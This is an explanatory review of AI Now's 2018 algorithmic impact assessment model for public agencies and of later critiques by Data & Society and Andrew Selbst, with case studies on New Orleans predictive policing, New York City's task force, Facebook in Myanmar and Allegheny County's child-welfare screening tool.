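# Criticisms of AI Now's 2018 Algorithmic Impact Assessment model and the scholarship that followed

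## What AI Now proposed in 2018 and which failures it foresaw

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented evaluation of an automated system's likely effects on people, normally done before the system is used. In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, published an influential AIA framework for public agencies. Scholars have since disputed whether such assessments can hold anyone to account, and several governments have introduced their own assessment requirements, often with fewer safeguards than AI Now wanted.

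AI Now wrote about US agencies that already relied on automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or informs decisions about people, together with its data and the staff who use it. Courts consulted risk scores for defendants, police forces tried to predict crime, and school districts used statistical models to rate teachers. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, pointed out that few agencies had any duty to disclose such systems, so the public knew only what journalists, researchers and records requests could uncover. The requests often worked poorly. University of Maryland students who asked all fifty states about criminal risk-assessment algorithms sometimes had to explain to records officials what these algorithms were. In 2017 the institute had called on core public agencies to stop using unaudited "black box" systems. The AIA was a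 milder way to decide, system by system, where use was acceptable, if anywhere.

AI Now based its model mainly on the environmental impact statement, the report that US federal agencies must prepare under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) before major actions such as building a highway. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and responds to them, a procedure called notice and comment. AI Now's assessments would likewise be public and take place before the agency committed itself. Reisman and colleagues conceded that environmental impact statements had not solved environmental degradation, but said they had made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and had informed the public. For the claim about agencies, they cited a 2008 law review article that reported it as an opinion many people held.

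Two existing privacy tools came close to what Reisman and colleagues wanted. A privacy impact assessment is an organisation's review of how a system collects, uses and shares personal information. A data protection impact assessment, which European Union law requires for high-risk processing of personal data, examines how that processing could harm the people concerned. Reisman and colleagues objected that organisations do not share the European assessments with the public, and that the procedure has no built-in review by outside researchers and no way for individuals to contest the result.

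### The procedure, and what it might have caught in New Orleans

AI Now's running example came from a news report that was only weeks old. In February 2018, Type Investigations (2018) and The Verge published the journalist Ali Winston's account of a policing programme in New Orleans. The data-mining company Palantir had let the city's police use its software free of charge since 2012. An analyst used it to trace links between people through gang records, jail telephone calls, social media and the cards on which officers record encounters with the public. The city used these links to list roughly 3,900 people it considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence, as shooters or victims. Because the software was a gift, the agreement never went through public procurement, and the president of the city council had never heard of it.

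AI Now's model would have required an agency to complete an AIA before deploying any automated decision system, whether the agency had bought the system, accepted it as a donation or paid for it with a grant.

The agency would begin by publishing its own definition of "automated decision system", even if it believed it had no such systems, so that outsiders could dispute what the definition covered. The definition would have mattered in New Orleans, where Palantir's software showed connections and a human analyst judged who was in danger. In 2016 a Palantir engineer advised the police against ranking people by number and praised keeping analysts in the loop. A definition limited to tools that score people could therefore have excluded the programme. The sample definition that Reisman and colleagues offered for a criminal justice agency could also have excluded it, because that definition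 covers tools for measuring a defendant's risk of reoffending, while the police picked people for their ties to a shooter or a victim, whether or not those people faced a charge.

The next element is public disclosure of each system's purpose, reach, rules for internal use and timetable. With this disclosure, the council would have known that the programme existed, and defence lawyers would have known what to ask for. The former police chief, Ronal Serpas, said that the software had helped to identify gang members whom prosecutors later charged with racketeering. In one of those cases the government gave the defence more than 60,000 pages of evidence, none of which mentioned Palantir, according to a source familiar with the trial. Another convicted man, Kentrell Hickerson, went to court over the non-disclosure after the programme became public. The district attorney's spokesman said that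 the software had played no role in Hickerson's prosecution, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans ends its Palantir predictive policing program* (2018).

The agency then assesses the system itself, looking for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities. It says how it will address these problems and why the system will do those communities more good than harm. Reisman and colleagues wanted officials to talk to the people affected at this stage, before any formal comment. An honest self-assessment in New Orleans would have had to start with the officers' cards, because a network built from them partly reflects whom the police chose to stop. The police chief had made the number of cards a measure of performance, and officers filled out over 70,000 in 2011 and 2012, many for encounters that led to no arrest.

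Alongside its self-assessment, the agency proposes a plan to give outside researchers access once the system is running, for example within six months. Researchers might need training data or a record of past decisions, and they would publish their findings. In New Orleans, two outside evaluators from the University of Cincinnati, professors Nicholas Corsaro and Robin Engel, studied the violence-reduction strategy that the software served. They had also helped design the gang database that fed the software, but neither knew about the forecasting. Corsaro found no statistically significant fall in homicides in the targeted neighbourhoods that coincided with the programme's start, but he had no opportunity to test the forecasts themselves.

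The agency publishes all of this for public comment, either as one document or in stages, before it makes its final decision. If the agency has hidden a system, assessed it poorly or let a vendor claim too much secrecy, and does not correct the problem after the comment period, members of the public can go to an oversight body or a court. Finally, the agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule, for example every two years, with only a light update where little has changed. The New Orleans agreement was extended three times without any such review. Meanwhile, the police kept using the software, but the city held fewer meetings to offer jobs and services to people at risk. It held eight between 2012 and 2014 and three in the next three years. A renewed assessment should have revealed that change.

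Reisman and colleagues thought that an AIA would have led to closer scrutiny of the New Orleans police programme, and possibly to its rejection. That is plausible, since the mayor's office announced about two weeks after the exposé that it would not renew the agreement. But the police would first have had to disclose the programme, which key council members had not known about for six years. People can use a right to challenge an undisclosed system only after they find out about it, and in New Orleans it took an investigative reporter to uncover the programme.

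### The weaknesses its authors named

AI Now recognized that an agency could treat the AIA as a box to tick and then forget, and compared this risk to workplace training on sexual harassment. AI Now's safeguard was the challenge process, which is very important because the agency describes and judges its own conduct at every earlier step.

AI Now proposed that agencies deal with trade secrecy before signing a contract, when they can still require the vendor to waive secrecy over anything that bears on accountability, such as test results and evidence of unequal effects on different groups. An agency could treat a refusal as a warning. AI Now thought the existence of a system, its purpose and the findings of the assessment were unlikely to be trade secrets at all. It also expected vendors to compete for public business on openness. New Orleans is an awkward case for that expectation, because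 the city received for free a system that can cost other police forces millions of dollars a year, and so had little reason to press the donor.

AI Now warned that too broad a definition of "automated decision system" would require an agency to assess the spell-checker in its word processor, while too narrow a one would miss the software that assigns children to schools. Even the European Union's definition of profiling, which AI Now considered a reasonable starting point, covers the evaluation of individuals and so misses tools that forecast crime by place. AI Now proposed that each agency write a definition suited to its work, open it to public comment and revise it as technology changed.

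Reisman and colleagues warned that outside review could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities. Auditors on the agency's own staff would be cheaper but open to capture, meaning control by the agency they are supposed to oversee. Reisman and colleagues suggested that legislatures consider creating an independent, government-wide body resembling an inspector general's office, paying external auditors, and supporting community boards that would review research proposals. The procedure does not require an agency to wait until this funding is available.

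AI Now also warned that assessors might record the effects on a dominant culture and overlook everyone else. Residents of a historically Black neighbourhood in Corpus Christi, Texas, had won a multi-million-dollar settlement after an environmental assessment failed to foresee that a planned highway would segregate them further. AI Now hoped that notice and comment would prevent such errors. However, environmental impact statements already go through public comment, so the example is about as much evidence against the remedy as for it.

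The largest gap is in the challenge process. Reisman and colleagues mention an "agency oversight body" without describing who would appoint its members, how independent they would be or what they could order. They gave the inspector-general-style office the job of supporting research and community engagement, and did not mention hearing complaints. The proposal therefore leaves open who would decide challenges, a question that researchers at Data & Society put at the centre of their critique in 2021.

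AI Now also did not specify the legal standard a judge should apply when someone challenges an assessment. A judge might check only that the agency had completed each step, ask whether the assessment was reasonable, or decide whether the system does more harm than good. AI Now wanted the public to be able to stop a system that fails to benefit affected communities, which seems to require a ruling on the merits. Yet the precedent it cited was a Santa Clara County, California, law that requires a political vote, in which elected supervisors must approve new surveillance technology. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) offers little help, since courts have narrowed it to a duty to study environmental effects. The proposal also lacks other practical details, including who may bring a challenge and whether the agency must hold off while one is pending.

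### New York City's task force

New York City was an early test of the proposal. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms. Officials objected that this was impractical and a security risk. By December the council had removed every disclosure requirement and left only a task force, which had 18 months to recommend how the city should govern automated decision systems. Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote the AIA report, was a member.

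The history comes largely from the task force's critics. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" that AI Now published with a coalition of advocates, recounts that the coalition sent the task force detailed recommendations in August 2018, along with the names of more than 127 experts and organisations. The chairs thanked the coalition but did not follow up. In April 2019 they told the city council that the members had not agreed on a definition of an automated decision system or examined any in use in the city, and that the city had no plans to list its systems.

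The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report that November, and the report supports much of the complaint. Members eventually reviewed four systems. They spent months on the problem of definition that AI Now had illustrated with a spell-checker. They found the law's definition so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet, could not agree on a better one, and settled for criteria to decide which systems deserved attention first.

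The task force recommended an internal process in which agencies would check high-priority systems for unequal effects on protected groups, following guidelines from a new central office. This was the nearest equivalent to an algorithmic impact assessment, a term the recommendations never use. Affected communities could comment where this was "legally permissible and operationally feasible", and agencies could bring in outside experts if they chose. The task force did not require agencies to do the check before buying a system. People with complaints would use existing channels and an online portal. Members disagreed about whether the central office should have enforcement powers, and the recommendations did not include them. In effect, the task force kept self-assessment but dropped the parts of the 2018 design that would have let outsiders contest it.

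AI Now's shadow report followed on 4 December. Richardson and the other contributors had written it in anticipation of the city's report, so it responds more to the city's process than to the report's text. They again urged the city to require an AIA before an agency acquires or develops a system, with a published self-assessment, a comment period and replies to the comments. They also specified some of what the 2018 report had left vague, proposing that people be able to sue when an agency's use of a system was the proximate cause of an injury, and to contest an agency's decision to leave a system off its public list. The right to sue gives a court a definite question to decide, but it applies only after a deployed system has injured someone, while the challenge proposed in 2018 was supposed to stop a bad system before deployment.

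The city did not adopt the proposal. On the day the task force reported, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer to write guidelines and advise agencies (New York City Office of the Mayor, *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order to Establish Algorithms Management and Policy*, 2019). The council later required agencies to list the automated decision systems they had used each year. De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and moved its duties to a new technology office, according to City & State New York's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

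In November 2025, the New York City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills closer to the 2018 idea. The bills provide for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to audit agencies' tools, investigate complaints from the public and publish a list of the systems it had assessed before deployment (New York City Council, 2025). Having a separate city office assess the tools removes one objection to self-assessment. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the council in October that the bills still lacked specific audit criteria. The city's wider record on AI was still patchy the following summer. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reported that the state comptroller had found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023.

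## Data & Society in 2021: impacts, harms and who passes judgement

AI Now left open who would decide a challenge to an agency's assessment. In March 2021, five researchers connected with Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, took up that question in a conference paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh and Madeleine Clare Elish had compared impact assessments in five older fields: city finances, the environment, human rights, privacy and data protection. They argued that everything else depends on who decides, and that nobody can settle what an assessment should measure without also settling who must answer for the results, and to whom.

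### How a harm becomes an impact

A harm is something a person suffers, and an impact is the measurable proxy an assessor records for it. *Assembling Accountability*, a June 2021 Data & Society report by the same five authors, illustrates the difference with a hiring algorithm. The impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone is unfairly denied a job. An employer could equalise the error rates and still reject people unfairly, for example by screening everyone for a trait irrelevant to the work. Facial recognition can harm people when it matches the wrong face, and also when it matches the right one, if the fear of being identified keeps them away from a protest.

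Nobody can observe an impact directly, so assessors estimate it by comparing the world with a project to a world without it. Metcalf and colleagues call this as much a thought experiment as an empirical exercise. For a planned power plant, assessors might compare the expected level of pollutants in a river with the level if nobody built the plant. That measurement leaves out the harms people care about, which are illness, spoiled crops and lost enjoyment of the river. This gap between measured impacts and actual harms can be dangerous. Risk assessments once helped to set permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children.

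Someone must also decide who is responsible for an effect. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) give the example of credit scores, which companies now also use to judge housing applications and set insurance premiums. If a low score costs someone a flat, the landlord, the scoring company and the lender that reported the debt all contributed. Losing the flat is a harm whoever is to blame, but it counts as an impact in an assessment only when somebody has to answer for it.

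In turn, a body that judges a project needs an agreed set of effects to judge. The same negotiations therefore settle what counts as an impact and who is responsible for it. The authors call this co-construction, a term from science and technology studies, and stress that a constructed impact can still be real.

Who answers to whom shapes what gets measured. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, which answers to local voters, commissioned a fiscal impact assessment of a proposed development. The consultants translated the quality of schools, the safety of streets and the supply of jobs into one figure, the effect on the city's budget. US federal agencies assess their own effects on privacy, and according to Data & Society they measure them largely as risks to the agency, such as fines or lost public trust.

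If the assessment process defines what counts as an impact, it is hard to tell whether the process has missed a harm. A second assessment would raise the same doubt, a problem Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress. They think only a legitimate forum can end it, by bringing together people with different expertise, including those affected, until the participants agree that the assessment covers enough.

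The regress is a real problem for an assessor working alone, but Metcalf and colleagues overstate it when they write that there is no way to delimit harms without an assessment process. A man arrested because of a false facial recognition match knows he has been harmed. Journalists and academics with no official role have exposed many such harms. These people still lack somebody with a duty to count the harm and act on it.

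### Actor and forum

Metcalf and colleagues take their idea of accountability from a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Metcalf and colleagues are stricter, since they want a forum that can order changes to a system or provide a remedy. Bad publicity could count as a consequence under Bovens's wording, but it would not meet their standard.

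An organisation that assesses itself and then decides what to do about the findings is both actor and forum. It can also come to define for itself what the law requires, a process known as legal endogeneity. Metcalf and colleagues prefer self-study to no study, but they say it lacks the outside pressure that accountability usually needs.

They contrast this with environmental assessment. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants to assess the effects, while the federal Bureau of Land Management took public comments and decided on the permit. These roles are less separate when a federal agency plans its own project, because the agency is responsible for both the environmental statement and the decision, and the courts are the main outside check. AI Now's proposal resembles this second arrangement.

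Metcalf and colleagues read AI Now's 2018 proposal as a way to make agencies answerable to the public, which would also force vendors to be more open. They do not accuse AI Now of merging actor and forum. Data & Society later identified the forum as the democratic process (elections and public comments) and litigation. It grouped the proposal with Canada's scored questionnaire and thought both resembled fiscal and privacy assessments. In its view, such rules mainly address secrecy, and preventing harms such as racial bias in predictive policing would depend on people using the disclosed information to press officials or sue.

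This reading is somewhat unfair to AI Now, which wanted the public to be able to stop a system. But the public at large is a weak forum, because it cannot summon an official, demand an answer or issue an order. Watkins and colleagues warn that public participation is not the same as accountability to the public. Officials can hold a consultation just to appear to care, and opponents can exploit a badly designed comment procedure to discredit it.

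### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook was under pressure over its role in the violence in Myanmar, from which some 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The company hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to carry out a human rights impact assessment. The consultants interviewed Facebook employees and about 60 potentially affected people and other stakeholders. They reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. One risk to the right to security was that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence.

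Metcalf and colleagues objected that the consultants had described effects on abstract rights and left out what had happened to people. By their account, the consultants' report never mentioned the refugee crisis and mentioned genocide twice, once when discussing Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and once when discussing how Facebook could help victims obtain remedies. The consultants had followed the standard human rights framework, which uses the term "rights holders", so the omission was not necessarily an attempt to protect the client.

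Facebook chose the assessor and decided whether to publish the findings and which recommendations to follow. It published the findings, which is unusual. It also removed accounts linked to the military, including that of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the removals to both public pressure and the assessment. How much the assessment contributed is uncertain, because at least some military officials had already been removed when the consultants wrote their report.

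The case is good evidence that assessors can follow their method faithfully and still leave out the main harm. It is weaker evidence that an outside forum would have prevented this, because a forum using the same framework might have accepted the same vocabulary.

### The child-welfare score in Allegheny County

The other case involves a public agency, the kind of body that AI Now had in mind. In 2015 the child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, invited proposals for a tool to help staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. The resulting Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses records from the police, schools, mental health services and other agencies, sometimes covering several generations of a family. It predicts whether someone will report the child again if staff don't investigate the first report, and whether the child will end up in foster care if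 they do.

Both outcomes are actions that callers, officials and courts take in response to a family, and the designers used them as stand-ins for harm to a child. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studied the tool for her book *Automating Inequality*, argued that most of the racial bias came from "the very way the model defines maltreatment". If people have reported some families more readily than others, the tool will predict that they will do so again.

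No law required an algorithmic impact assessment, but researchers examined this tool more thoroughly than almost any other in US government. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues studied whether its predictions were similarly accurate for different groups. Two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, asked whether it would produce better outcomes than the alternatives, and assumed that families would mostly experience an investigation as support. Eubanks met struggling families who avoided asking for help because each contact with the office could raise their score. Data & Society remarked that someone who read all three accounts might think they described different systems.

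Some of the reviewers were close to the project. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-led the team that built the tool, also co-authored the fairness study, and the designers had asked for the ethical analysis. These ties do not make either review wrong. Even Eubanks thought that Allegheny was probably a best case for machine learning in social services, and Data & Society called the process of creating the tool exemplary.

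Still, no forum had the authority to weigh equal accuracy against parents' fear of asking for help. Under AI Now's procedure, the parents' complaint could have entered the public record during the comment period, and someone could then have taken it to court, but the judge would have had no standard for choosing between the accounts.

### Ten components, and how AI Now's proposal fares

Data & Society compared older assessments, identified ten components that every impact assessment has, and listed ways each component can fail.

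| Component | What it settles | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or norm backs the assessment | Vague rules; conflicting purposes; no staff or money; no shared norms |
| Actor and forum | Who answers to whom | The actor judges itself; the forum has no power; the actor defines compliance |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Too many exemptions; a trigger that comes too late to change the system |
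| Time frame | When to assess, and how often | Too early; only after the harm; too rarely |
| Public access | Who can read the assessment | Secrecy; unreadable documents |
| Public consultation | Who has a say | Unpaid work for participants; comments that change nothing; barriers for vulnerable people |
| Method | How to gather evidence | Too few disciplines; checklists remote from real life; measures remote from harms |
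| Assessors | Who does the work | Too little expertise; no access to the design; a list of harms closed too soon; conflicts of interest |
| Impacts | What to measure | Harms that fit no common scale; findings that suggest no remedy; guesswork about the world without the system |
| Harms and redress | What happens about actual harm | Harms that nobody assessed; no way to report them |

Data & Society used several of these components to describe AI Now's proposal. They identified procurement as the trigger, noted that the assessment comes before deployment, and said the proposal strongly emphasized public access and consultation. They also mistakenly named New York City's government as the proposal's source of legitimacy. Reisman and colleagues addressed public agencies in general and used New York's purchasing process as an example.

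Watkins and colleagues did not check AI Now's proposal against their list of failures. Doing so here gives mixed results. The proposal, by Reisman and colleagues, does well on timing. Watkins and colleagues observe that an early assessment can still change a design but will miss effects that appear only in use, while a late one finds these effects after people have suffered them. AI Now asked for both an assessment before adoption and regular renewals afterwards. It also did well on which systems trigger an assessment, because it included donated ones, although an agency could still exempt a system through its own definition. The proposal asked for a detailed evaluation for experts and a non-technical summary for everyone else, which should reduce the problem of unreadable documents.

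The proposal is weaker on method. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to identify in advance the issues and potential harms they would evaluate, and to standardise the process so that results would be comparable. Each agency would therefore decide what its own assessment looked for, although the public could comment on its choices. AI Now did tell agencies to look beyond the software at the history of discrimination around it and at how staff use its output, but a standard list can miss new harms, as Data & Society warn. The agency would also carry out the assessment itself, a conflict of interest that outside researchers could correct only after deployment.

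AI Now's test for impacts is whether a system does more good than harm. Watkins and colleagues point out that this cost-benefit reasoning can excuse severe harm to a few people because many others gain a little. A successful challenge could stop a system, but AI Now did not say what redress people already harmed by it should receive.

### Who chooses the measurements

In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) worry more about who designs an assessment than about who carries it out. They accept that companies will inevitably do some of the assessing themselves, especially before a system is in use. The worst case, they write, is that companies "get to choose the metrics". A company could then report every figure honestly and still miss the harm.

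This form of capture can happen without bad faith. Developers already calculate error rates for their own purposes, so these are among the easiest figures to report. Metcalf and colleagues note that US research on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on the groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. They attribute this partly to companies wanting to limit their liability and agencies wanting to show compliance. Hiring an outside auditor may not help, because the client sets the scope of the audit. Once a regulator has accepted a set of figures as adequate, critics who propose a better measure also have to displace the established one.

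Moss and colleagues saw this danger in two proposals. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have required large companies to assess certain systems but let them decide whether to publish the results. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act relied heavily on developers to declare their own compliance. Moss and colleagues thought neither text explained well enough how to set the standards for measurement.

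The warning was a forecast, because few rules on algorithmic assessment existed in 2021. Watkins and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether such assessments would be effective, or even desirable. The forecast also applies, though less directly, to AI Now's proposal, because public agencies rely heavily on vendors to explain how their systems work. AI Now would have required vendors to give up secrecy over their test results, but vendors would often have chosen the tests.

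### Why the authors drafted no model law

*Assembling Accountability* does not offer legislators a model bill. It leaves open whether the same rules should cover companies and government. It also leaves open whether a government agency should be able to order changes to a private company's system, or whether third-party certification would be enough. This is awkward because the paper criticises other proposals for lacking a forum that can demand changes.

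Data & Society argue that an assessment process can address harms only if affected communities help to shape it, and that people cannot see what to measure until they know who is involved. They also doubt that one process could suit every use of algorithms. Metcalf and colleagues add that a regulator cannot decree the list of impacts, because it lacks the necessary research, technical expertise and access to affected communities. They cite environmental assessment as a precedent, where Congress created the duty to assess and decades of litigation, research and public argument then established what an adequate environmental statement contains.

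This is a good reason to leave the measurements open, but a weaker one for leaving the institutions open. A legislature does not need to know every harm an algorithm might cause before deciding whether companies must publish assessments, who may challenge them and who can halt a deployment. Environmental law could develop through litigation because Congress had created a definite duty that people could sue over. Moss and colleagues come closer to a prescription when they ask lawmakers to create a duty to assess, to support measurement methods that industry does not wholly determine, and to focus on statements that document the methods used and the expected impacts. They do not say which body should hear disputes about those statements or what it could order.

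Leaving the rules open also carries a risk, and *Assembling Accountability* puts vague law first in its list of failures. If a statute leaves the methods to develop over time, the organisations with the most data and staff can develop them first, and these will often be the companies under assessment. The report's proposed safeguard is consensus among companies, regulators, researchers and affected communities. In Allegheny County, however, careful people studied the same tool and disagreed. Settling their disagreement would have required someone with powers that only a legislature could give.

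## Selbst in 2021: how organisations reshape the duty to assess

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst 2021) examines what happens to a legislated duty to assess when an organisation has to carry it out, usually alongside work it considers more important. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former colleague of three of the Data & Society authors, treats AIAs as regulation of private firms and says that AIAs in the public sector need a different discussion. His argument is therefore not an objection to AI Now's proposal as written, though parts of it may apply to public agencies too.

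Selbst wants an AIA to make developers think about harm early, while a design is still easy to change. He also wants it to leave a record of what they decided and why, so that others can hold them to account and lawmakers can write better rules later. He thinks this approach suits algorithms because developers know the most about possible harms but have little incentive to investigate them, and the public has no other way to find out.

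### Open and closed questions

Canada's federal government requires its agencies to fill in an AIA questionnaire, which had around 60 questions when Selbst wrote. Most were multiple choice, and the total points from the answers determined which of four impact levels applied.

Selbst imagines a team answering the questions on data for a hiring algorithm. The team reports that the system uses personal data from a single source. These answers don't show whether the personal data made the results more or less discriminatory, or why the team relied on one source, which is cheaper than several but more likely to be biased. It may have been the only dataset in existence, or the alternatives may have cost too much. Selbst would ask the team to describe all its training data, say where the data came from and who controls them, explain why it chose them, and predict the effects of that choice.

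A study by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, which Selbst cites, gives a better idea of what such answers could contain. They followed data scientists at a company that finds potential borrowers for car dealers. The company wanted to stop dealers from leaving, so the team set out to send them better leads. The team first treated this as a problem of matching leads to dealers, then as one of finding people who could get a loan. It ended up predicting whether someone's credit score was above or below 500, because its data gave scores only in overlapping 50-point ranges. Selbst wants an AIA from which an outsider could reconstruct that whole sequence, while a drop-down menu would probably record only the final prediction task.

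Closed questions also fix the list of harms in advance. Selbst illustrates this with a satirical paper in which Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin apply existing audit frameworks to an algorithm that chooses which elderly people to turn into food, and find it fair, accountable and transparent.

This case for open questions is convincing if the aim is to learn about systems, but less so if the aim is to control firms. A firm can answer an open question at length and reveal very little, while an official can at least check whether a yes or a no is true. An assessment could use both kinds of question. Canada's questionnaire asked for some written answers, which the government published but did not score.

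### How firms use their discretion

A regulator who reads a firm's claim that it used the only suitable dataset will often need the firm's help to check it. Because the assessment depends on the firm's knowledge, Selbst concludes that "the industry will have a hand in its own governance". He doubts that outside assessors would solve this, since they would depend on the industry for fees and benefit from a reputation for being friendly to clients.

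Firms use this discretion under pressure to make money and avoid lawsuits. One of Selbst's medical examples shows how strong the pressure to avoid lawsuits could be. Suppose that doctors miss a condition in 20% of patients, and that an AI tool would miss it in 15%, with no way for doctors to know which cases it gets wrong. A patient misdiagnosed by a doctor might be able to sue for malpractice, but one misdiagnosed by the tool probably could not, because a hospital is hardly negligent for adopting something that saves lives. A lawsuit could become possible again if staff had ignored documentation showing that the tool often fails for a particular group of patients. Selbst offers this as a reason to require AIAs, but it also gives a firm's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

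Legal managerialism occurs when an organisation's aims and habits reshape a legal duty it carries out, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found that employers talk more about diversity than about discrimination because the business case for diversity is easier to make. Similarly, Ari Waldman found that technology companies took data security more seriously than consumer privacy because a security failure has a clearer effect on profits.

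Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity extends this to the courts. Employment law forbids discrimination but often leaves unclear what employers must do to comply. Employers respond by setting up human resources offices, appointing diversity officers and running training courses. Over time, people come to treat these measures as compliance itself. Eventually judges accept them as evidence that an employer has obeyed the law, even if the workplace is no fairer, so employers in effect write the law that applies to them.

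Selbst expects the same to happen to AIAs, because the law would have to be somewhat ambiguous to leave room for firms' expertise. He sees early signs in companies' voluntary work on "AI ethics". Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd found that the employees responsible for ethics faced pressure from investors to treat it as a way to avoid business risks. Companies also created checklists and ethics boards, and recast moral questions as technical ones that their engineers could solve. This evidence supports the theory's account of organisations but can't support its account of judges, since no law required the ethics work and no court had to decide whether it was good enough.

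Some evidence supports a more hopeful view. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued that companies take privacy more seriously when they manage it as an ordinary business risk. Edelman herself accepted that committed compliance staff can make a hollow structure effective. But managerialism does the most damage when protecting people costs money, which is when a legal duty matters most.

### Publication, capture and community power

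AI Now wanted agencies to publish their assessments and respond to comments. Selbst doubts that lawmakers should always demand this of private firms, because publication could expose trade secrets and a comment period is slow. He also expects firms to lobby against such a law and, if it passes, to write vaguer assessments that reveal less to competitors and critics. European data protection law instead lets companies work with a regulator without publishing the result.

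Selbst recognises that secrecy makes capture more likely, because outsiders cannot see whether the regulator has become too close to the firms. He suggests that regulators could publish reports on what they learn without revealing each firm's assessment. Such reports might work for sharing general lessons about technology, but they would offer little protection against capture, since a captured regulator would be writing them. Selbst leaves the choice open and would pick whichever arrangement gets firms to do the assessment properly.

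Selbst's doubts apply less strongly to the 2018 proposal. He accepts that people can expect more openness from government than from a private company, and a public agency can make disclosure a condition of buying a system.

Selbst does fault AI Now's model on community power, saying that none of the AIA proposals, including an earlier one of his own, has a workable plan for involving affected communities, let alone giving them power over a system. A single comment period allows no back-and-forth, and community groups often lack the technical and legal knowledge to use it well. Leaving consultation to firms is no better, because firms are used to studying their customers. Michael Madaio and colleagues, who interviewed people working on AI fairness, gave the example of a researcher who tests predictive policing software by asking the police what they think of it but never speaks to the people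 they police.

Selbst thinks communities must eventually have some control over these systems. He points to experiments with review boards and participatory design, but the problems he lists are still unsolved: who pays for participation, which groups count as affected, and who may speak for them.

### Minimum standards, penalty defaults and leading firms

To reduce the ambiguity that can let firms rewrite a duty, Selbst proposes that an AIA law set minimum substantive standards, including which harms firms must count, and leave firms flexibility above that floor. He accepts Metcalf and colleagues' warning that the impacts in an assessment are only proxies for harms. They thought a regulator could not simply decree the list of impacts, but he thinks leaving the list to the assessor is worse.

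Concrete standards are easier to check, but Selbst acknowledges that they also encourage firms to do the minimum and to treat the regulator as an opponent. A concrete standard can also miss the harm, as equal error rates can in Data & Society's hiring example.

Selbst also considers how to make firms do good assessments. A fine for not filing one would get assessments filed without improving them. One alternative is a penalty default, a bad outcome that applies automatically unless the firm cooperates. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen identified one in NEPA, where a full environmental impact statement is so expensive that developers adopt accepted environmental practices to qualify for a much shorter assessment. Selbst suggests that a firm could likewise skip the full AIA if it built its system in ways that regulators had already judged adequate. This would reward better design but produce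 less of the documentation he wants. Regulators would also need to be sure that a method that worked in one setting was safe in another.

The third remedy relies on firms imitating each other. Some firms do more than the law requires, and sociologists have found that organisations in the same field tend to grow alike, partly because they copy each other and partly because their staff share professional norms. If a few leading firms took AIAs seriously, others might follow. Selbst admits that Edelman and Waldman saw the same process spread empty compliance, and that leading firms can be unreliable. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru helped develop "model cards", short documents describing what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups, while they led ethics work at Google. By his account, Google fired both of them within a few months but kept trying to use the cards. Other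 firms could copy the cards without giving anyone the authority to act on what they show.

### Can documentation succeed when many firms evade the duty?

Selbst expects "liability avoidance and the profit motive" to keep AIAs, at least in the short term, from fully achieving their goal of getting firms to think about harm early. He thinks they will achieve it only in firms "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". He is more optimistic about documentation, because regulators can still learn from other firms' AIAs when one firm files a useless one, and another description adds little once enough firms have described similar problems. By contrast, when a firm evades an anti-discrimination law, its employees lose their protection.

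Whether this is right depends on which firms comply. Suppose a hundred firms sell hiring software and thirty document it honestly. If all hundred struggle with the same poor data on past employees, thirty accounts are enough to show the problem. But if the thirty are also the most careful firms, a regulator who relies on their reports will underestimate how often hiring software discriminates.

The second possibility seems more likely, partly because of a trucking industry study that Selbst cites. It found that companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to go beyond environmental rules, while small firms in fierce competition felt little social pressure to do so. Fear of liability could also distort the honest firms' reports, since the facts most useful to the public would often help a plaintiff most too.

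Regulators may learn enough from partial compliance to understand how firms build these systems, where projects tend to go wrong and what to ask next. But they can't reliably use it to estimate how much harm the systems do or to find the worst ones. Requiring every firm to report a few specific test results would help, and Selbst's minimum standards could include that requirement.

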